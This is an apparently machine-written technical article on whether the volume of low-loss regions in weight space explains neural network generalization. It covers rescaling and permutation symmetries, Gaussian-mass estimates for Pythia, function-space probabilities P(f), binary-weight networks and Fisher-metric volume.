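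Larger datasets can prevent the collapse. In the MNIST experiment by Xiao and colleagues, variational inference with 512 hidden neurons reached 98.1% test accuracy, close to the 98.4% of samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. Under both methods, many weights still had a standard deviation close to the prior's value of 1, which suggests that those weights were unnecessary.

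The gap formula applies only to symmetries that preserve volume and, in effect, the prior. Permutations preserve both. ReLU rescaling generally changes volume and always changes the Gaussian density along an orbit, so the formula does not cover it.

One remedy is to average q over the permutations and adjust the KL term to match, as Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) do in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*. They prove that the symmetrized distribution fits the posterior strictly better, and report better predictions in experiments.

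Sampling methods have to move between copies or explore only a few of them. Wider networks may make this easier. Kobialka and colleagues extend the two-weight network to M hidden neurons, whose output is x times the sum of M products. With one neuron and a weak prior, the posterior for the two weights is shaped like a butterfly, with one wing for each branch of the hyperbola. As M grows, the wings of each neuron's posterior merge into a round cloud around the origin. If the products must add up to β, the covariance between each neuron's two weights is β/M, and their variances approach the prior's.

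The merging makes the posterior easier to explore but also brings it closer to the prior. In a very wide network of this kind, each weight's posterior distribution is almost the same as its prior, and only the weights together carry information about the function.

### Estimating the mass around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose apply a Gaussian measure to trained networks: the distribution of the starting weights, under which every region has finite mass. They chose this measure after first considering ordinary volume and finding that some real neighbourhoods have infinite volume, for instance because of unused inputs.

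They also replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained network, which they call the anchor, and those of a network with changed weights. They average this divergence over a set of inputs, which don't need labels. The neighbourhood is the star-shaped region around the anchor in which the average stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

A KL threshold is also stricter than a loss threshold. In the two-weight classifier with cross-entropy, scaling up the weights never takes them out of the low-loss region, but it raises the KL divergence by making the output probabilities more extreme than the anchor's. The KL neighbourhood is therefore part of a band around the anchor's orbit. The full band still has infinite area, because rescaling along the orbit doesn't change the outputs, so the Gaussian is needed as well.

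For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate the mass as

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8).

They measured the divergence on 20 text sequences containing 10,926 tokens. Expressed as a message length, the volume estimate is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store a parameter in single precision. Either the volume estimate is far too low or many of the trained weights lie where the starting distribution has very little density.

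The estimate is probably too low, because the longest lines from the anchor dominate the average and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. By Markov's inequality, the estimate has at most a 1 in 10^m chance of being too high by m orders of magnitude, but no similar limit applies to underestimates. To reduce the underestimation, Scherlis and Belrose sampled flatter directions more often, using statistics kept by Adam, a common optimizer. This raised the estimates, though they say it is unclear how close the new estimates are to the true value.

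They then repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison of good and bad minima on a larger image classifier, with 3.4 million weights. The network trained to give wrong answers on extra examples ended up with the smaller mass, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger mass for much of training. The order reversed only after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on held-out images and the loss on the extra examples diverged strongly from each other.

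### What the slope of n/2 can show

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff ε and found that, for Pythia, the estimated mass grew roughly as ε^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters. This is the rate for a minimum with no flat directions, whereas researchers studying the learning coefficient find smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian prior may cut off the flat directions.

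The two-weight network casts doubt on the second explanation. If its output noise has a variance of 1/2, the KL divergence from the anchor (1, 1) is (w1·w2 − 1)², the same as the loss. Here n/2 = 1, but the total Gaussian mass is proportional to s = ε^(1/2). The prior limits how far the flat direction extends without making it less flat, so the exponent stays at 1/2.

The sampling method offers another explanation. On nearly every straight line from (1, 1), the divergence rises with the square of the distance, so the line leaves the neighbourhood at a distance proportional to √ε. Raising that distance to the power n gives ε^(n/2), however many flat directions there are. Only a tiny share of lines would reveal a flat direction, and a sample of fixed size misses them when ε is small. In the two-weight network, the star-shaped area shrinks as ε^(3/4), yet a fixed sample of lines would eventually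 give a slope of 1. The same effect could produce the slope measured for Pythia, whether or not its true neighbourhood has flat directions.

### Local mass changes along an orbit

Rescaling the anchor maps its KL neighbourhood exactly onto the neighbourhood of the rescaled anchor, because all the outputs stay the same. But the Gaussian stays where it is, so the mass of the neighbourhood can change. For σ = 1 and a cutoff of 0.01, numerical integration in the two-weight network gives:

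| anchor | star-shaped area | local Gaussian mass | total mass of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.24 | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.0058 | 0.027 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.24 | 1.0 × 10^−8 | 0.027 |

All three anchors compute the same function, but the first has about a million times the local mass of the third. Their ordinary areas are equal only because this network has one weight on each side. In general, neither the local mass nor the local area is constant along an orbit.

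The effect can be far larger in a wide network. If a hidden neuron in the digit classifier has weights of the size expected under the prior, doubling its 785 incoming numbers and halving its 10 outgoing weights divides the local Gaussian mass by about 10^276, although it multiplies the ordinary volume by about 10^233. This calculation assumes that the neighbourhood is small compared with σ.

A fall in local mass during training can therefore mean that the function has become more complex, that the weights have moved away from the centre of the prior, or both. Scherlis and Belrose found such a fall in both Pythia and the image classifier. Comparing anchors at the points on their orbits where local mass is greatest would remove the effect of rescaling, but the result would still depend on the choice of σ.

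The total mass of all equivalent weights avoids this problem because it depends on the function, not on the choice of anchor. It also determines how often a random draw computes nearly the same function. In the table, the neighbourhood of (1, 1) contains about 42% of this total, because half lies on the negative branch and straight lines from (1, 1) cannot reach some of the positive branch.

For Pythia, the estimate covers only one neighbourhood, so it is not the probability of drawing the model's function. Counting the reordered copies would barely change its exponent of 360 million, even with several layers of 4,096 neurons, each of which has about 10^13,019 orderings. The mass missing along continuous orbits, and in parts that straight lines cannot reach, is much harder to bound.

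Even an exact total would describe random draws and not training. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two for any low-loss regions A and B:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[μ(A)/μ(B)] + ln[f(A)/f(B)].

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, μ is the region's mass under the starting distribution, and f is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Before training, f is 1 everywhere, so the second term is zero. Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the second term is also zero at the end of training for regions with equal loss. They think this is probably false for real networks and prefer a weaker version, in which the first term is still larger than the second after training.

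## Can volume be measured in function space instead?

The Gaussian mass of the whole band around w1·w2 = 1 is the same wherever on the band training ends. This idea extends to any network. Draw all the weights at random from a stated distribution p(θ), and define the probability of a function f as

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f]·p(θ) dθ,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The integral runs over all of weight space. It therefore includes every rescaling orbit, every reordered copy and every hidden symmetry, and nobody has to list them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, rescaling a trained network cannot change the P(f) of its function.

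The function computed by the two-weight network depends only on the product c = w1·w2, so P is the distribution of the product of two Gaussian numbers. Its density at c is K0(|c|/σ²)/(πσ²), where K0 is the same Bessel function as before. Any single value of c has probability zero, so comparing the probabilities of these functions requires either a density or a tolerance around each one.

### What still has to be chosen

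P(f) depends on the distribution of the weights. For example, in the two-weight network, σ strongly affects the comparison between products of 1 and 3. Classification can be less sensitive to σ. If a ReLU network without biases chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no label, so P(f) is the same for every σ.

The choice of inputs also matters, because two networks can agree on some inputs and differ on others, like the tanh networks that agreed at x = 1 but not at x = 0.1. Adding inputs splits functions into finer ones with smaller probabilities. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, ways to sort 100 images into two classes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed.

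The last choice is the tolerance. Comparing class labels requires no tolerance, because two labels either match or differ, but it leaves out how confident the network is.

Measuring functions directly, with no distribution over weights, would avoid the first choice, but ordinary volume has no counterpart in a space with infinitely many dimensions. A ball of radius 1 in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, one centred halfway out along each axis. If these small balls all have the same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume.

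Even in one dimension, whether a measure is uniform depends on the scale. In the two-weight network, the bands around c = 1 and c = 100, where c is the product of the weights, are equally wide in c, but the second is 100 times narrower in ln c. With a finite set of inputs, one can instead count every labelling once. But then the training labels carry no information about the test labels, and labellings that fit the training data get half the test images wrong on average.

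### Drawing networks at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) by direct sampling. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a string of 128 answers and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, functions.

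They drew up to 10^10 weight vectors and counted how often each function appeared. The probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which the function of rank r has probability

1 / (r·ln 2^128).

This gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can cover at most about ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. Changing the weight distribution had little effect on the curve.

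The most common functions were also simple, meaning that their answer strings compressed well. The theory behind the experiment gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, and this limit falls exponentially as the function becomes more complex. Complex functions therefore can't be common, though some simple functions may still be rare.

Direct sampling fails for image classifiers because almost no random network fits thousands of labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used the limit of infinitely wide layers. Each output sums contributions from many randomly drawn neurons, so as the layers widen, the outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, with a covariance that follows from the architecture and the inputs. This description, called a Gaussian process, doesn't contain the weights, so it doesn't contain their symmetries.

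Extending the two-weight network shows what the limit can change. Let the output be x times the sum of M products, divided by √M, and draw all the weights from a normal distribution with σ = 1. The table gives the probability that the number multiplying x lies within 0.1 of each target:

| hidden neurons, M | target 0 | target 1 | target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.027 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.034 | 0.0020 |
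| infinitely many | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.0009 |

In the narrowest network, the zero function is eight times as probable as the function with target 1, but in the limit it is only 1.6 times as probable. So the approximation can understate how much more probable a simple function is in a narrow network.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the approximation on networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons. They compared how often each labelling of ten digit images appeared in 10 million draws from the network and from the Gaussian process, and the frequencies agreed closely. But ten images have only 1,024 labellings, so the agreement is weak evidence about the far rarer labellings of thousands of images.

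A second approximation is needed to convert Gaussian outputs into labels, because the probability that thousands of correlated outputs all have the right sign has no simple formula. The researchers used expectation propagation, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor, and they report that it seems to overestimate probabilities. On 1,000 inputs, its log-probabilities differed from those of a cruder method by less than about 10%. For a log-probability of −500, a 10% difference changes the probability by a factor of about 10^22.

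These estimates lead to a limit on test error. Let P(D) be the total probability of all functions that fit the m training examples. If a learner picks among those functions in proportion to P(f), its average test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples. For a convolutional network and 10,000 digit images in two classes, the limit was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. That limit corresponds to a P(D) of about 10^−620. Counting every labelling equally would give 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010, and a limit just above 50%, which is no better than guessing. For photographs from CIFAR-10, the limit was 48.5% and the measured error 32.0%.

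### Does training follow these probabilities?

The limit on test error describes random draws, so it applies to SGD only if SGD finds each function about as often as random draws do. Mingard and colleagues tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images. They trained from a million random starting points, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly, and then compared the results with a million samples from the Gaussian process conditioned on the same training data.

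The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the runs and 90% of the samples, and the two methods typically gave them probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The agreement was much weaker when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. On 50 test images, functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Average test error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for training. Training still found nearly all the probable functions, but also many improbable ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that noisy labels reduce the differences in probability between functions, so other features of training have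 more influence.

Pakman and colleagues object that the comparison depends on infinite width and does not carry over directly to finite networks. The main experiment used squared error, so Mingard and colleagues conditioned on outputs near +1 or −1, not simply on correct labels as in the volume hypothesis. With cross-entropy, they had to use expectation propagation instead. They could compare only functions common enough to appear in a sample, so, as they acknowledge, it is a conjecture that SGD avoids the rest in the same proportions.

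Training settings also affect test error. With the optimizer Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The network and its weight distribution were unchanged, so P(f) cannot explain the difference.

P(f) may still be a useful predictor for a single trained network. Zhang and colleagues found that log P(f) tracked test error on digits and CIFAR-10 more reliably than flatness did. Log P(f) also tracked test error across variants of SGD for which flatness no longer did.

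### Networks whose weights are +1 or −1

Pakman and colleagues avoid the Gaussian process by allowing each weight only two values, +1 and −1. A network with N weights then has 2^N settings, and the volume of a region is the number of settings in it. Rescaling is impossible because doubling a weight gives a forbidden value, but reordering neurons is still a symmetry.

Flipping the signs of weights leaves the function unchanged only for some types of neuron. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still compute the same function. Pakman and colleagues use ReLU neurons, and setting each weight in w2·ReLU(w1·x) to 1 or −1 gives four different functions.

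Functions that need few neurons also keep much of their advantage when weights are binary. No weight can be zero, but two neurons cancel if they have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. In the smallest of the three networks, each of the 64 hidden neurons has 1,176 incoming weights. The incoming weights shared by a cancelling pair can therefore take about 10^354 settings, while the whole layer can be ordered in about 10^89 ways.

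That network has 75,958 weights in one convolutional layer, one hidden layer and ten outputs. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer, for a total of 76,282 weights, and a wider version has 128 hidden neurons and 151,862 weights. Pakman and colleagues trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and tested them on 10,000 images.

They wanted g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, estimates it with a random walk:

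1. Start with g equal to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor F to about 2.718.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by F, and record the visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace F with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue.

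If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk visits it too often, which pushes the estimate up. The estimates settle as F approaches 1. The longest run took 645 hours.

The method gives g only up to a constant factor, so it reveals the ratio between two regions but not the share of all settings that fit the data. The researchers also limited the search to a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. Among settings that fit every training image, g falls so steeply away from its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. They compared the accuracy at this peak with that of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set. The table shows gradient descent's lead in percentage points:

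| dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead generally shrinks as the data grow, though for the deeper MNIST network it rises again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues use the trend to reconcile two earlier results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until they found some that fit up to 32 examples. These networks generalized worse than SGD's. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and found that the typical low-loss network often did as well as or better than one trained by SGD.

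The trend looks less clear in error rates. For the base network on MNIST, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent's lead on MNIST therefore shrinks partly because both methods make fewer errors with more data. The experiment stops at 600 images, where gradient descent is still ahead in every case.

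### Measuring distance by the change in outputs

Dong and Cheng's metric brings functions into the measurement in a different way, because it measures a step in weight space by the change in the outputs. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use the same idea, with a sum over the training inputs instead of a mean. To leading order, the squared length of a small step v is then

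vᵀ·G·v, with G = JᵀJ,

where J contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. If the outputs define a probability distribution, the corresponding matrix is the Fisher information matrix, and the KL divergence caused by the step is about half the squared length. With Gaussian output noise of variance 1, the Fisher matrix is G itself.

For the two-weight network with its single input x = 1, J = (w2, w1), so

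G = [ w2², w1·w2 ; w1·w2, w1² ].

The metric G has eigenvalues w1² + w2² and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (w1, −w2), which points along the rescaling orbit. The volume of a region under G is ∫ √(det G) dθ. Since det G is the product of the eigenvalues, it is zero everywhere, and every region has zero volume. The same happens in any network with a continuous weight symmetry.

We must therefore leave out the null directions, but omitting the zero eigenvalue from the determinant is not enough. The integrand becomes √(w1² + w2²), and the area of the positive branch grows in proportion to the largest allowed weight R. At R = 100, this area is about 40, compared with an ordinary area of 1.84. We also have to integrate only across the orbits, not along them, which gives the length 2s found earlier.

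In larger networks, many null directions do not come from weight symmetries. With 1,000 training images, the digit classifier with 256 hidden neurons has at least 193,530 null directions out of 203,530, and rescaling accounts for only 256 of them. Discarding the other null directions treats functions that generalize differently as the same, as dividing out the data-dependent symmetries would. Computing G on additional inputs would distinguish more of these functions.

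Null directions are also null only locally. Moving from (1, 1) along the straight line (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product from 1 to 1 − t². The change is negligible for small t, but at t = 1 the network computes the zero function. Roy and colleagues use this to explain why a Gaussian fitted around trained weights often includes many functions that fit the data badly. The Gaussian spreads widely along the straight null directions, while the orbits curve away from them.

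The number of null directions can differ between minima. In a network with two smooth hidden neurons, one input and one output, a function that needs both neurons normally leaves no null directions, given enough inputs. If the neurons are duplicates, two of the four directions are null. At a small threshold s², the low-loss region is roughly a four-dimensional ball of radius s when both neurons are needed, and a disc of radius s when they are duplicates. For s = 0.01, the ball's volume is 4.9 × 10^−8 and the disc's area is 3.1 × 10^−4. If we record the outputs in units 100 times smaller, these become 4.9 and 3.1, and their order reverses.

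Chatterjee, Sajjan and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Constraints Regularize Neural Quantum State Learning*, face this problem with networks that represent quantum states. They report the number of directions in which the energy, which is their loss function, rises and the product of the curvatures in those directions. They also propose dividing a region's volume by the volume of all the states the network can represent, measured in the same number of dimensions. The ratio has no units, but it requires the total volume to be finite. Deciding which directions are null also requires a numerical cutoff, because very small curvatures are hard to distinguish from zero.

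### What survives a change of coordinates

Rescaling moves a network to another point in the same weight space, while reparametrization describes the same network in different coordinates, such as ln w1 in place of w1. Dinh and colleagues showed that a suitable change of coordinates can make any chosen minimum look much flatter or sharper than the others, and they concluded that flatness has no meaning unless the parametrization is fixed.

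*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces the problem to a metric that researchers use implicitly. Ordinary curvature assumes that the metric G is the identity matrix, but this matrix changes when the coordinates change. If H is the matrix of second derivatives at a minimum, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates, provided that G changes with them. Volume also stays the same if it includes the factor √(det G). The determinant of H alone can change, and so can the location of a probability density's peak when the density is relative to ordinary volume.

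Converting the metric along with the coordinates makes the eigenvalues of H independent of the coordinates, but they still vary along the orbit of equivalent weights, because rescaling does not preserve ordinary distance. If we change only the coordinates, to ln w1 and ln w2, the largest eigenvalue is 4 at every minimum on the positive branch. Converting the metric too restores the original values, 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Kristiadi and colleagues leave weight symmetries to future work.

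They also note that the Fisher matrix is not a valid metric for overparametrized networks, because it has zero eigenvalues. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity, δI. In the two-weight network, the determinant becomes δ(δ + w1² + w2²), which is positive but varies along each orbit, and the area of the band is infinite again.

A change of coordinates does not change probabilities if the weight distribution is converted too, and this requires no metric. Choosing a new Gaussian in the new coordinates instead gives a different prior and generally different values of P(f).

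### Output-based volume can erase the bias

For a classifier, the Fisher metric can give a finite total volume once the null directions are removed. Suppose the two-weight network gives "yes" a probability p at x = 1. A small change dp has Fisher length dp/√(p(1 − p)), and the whole range from 0 to 1 has length π. The cross-entropy is below 0.1 when p exceeds about 0.905, which covers 20% of that length, whereas the corresponding region of weight space filled 99.8% of a large square.

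But this measure ignores how much of weight space produces each output. If a network can produce every combination of probabilities on m inputs, the total volume is π^m, and each of the 2^m labellings gets an equal share. This is the uniform count of labellings again, which gives no reason to expect better test accuracy than guessing. P(f) is higher for some functions because the network's design gives them more weight space, and the output-based volume removes that difference.

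Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the same effect could occur in training. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric to choose its steps, so it behaves somewhat like SGD in function space. They argue that if the volume hypothesis is right, natural gradient descent should lower the training loss efficiently but generalize badly. They suggest that Adam and similar optimizers, which roughly approximate natural gradient descent, may sometimes generalize worse than SGD for the same reason.
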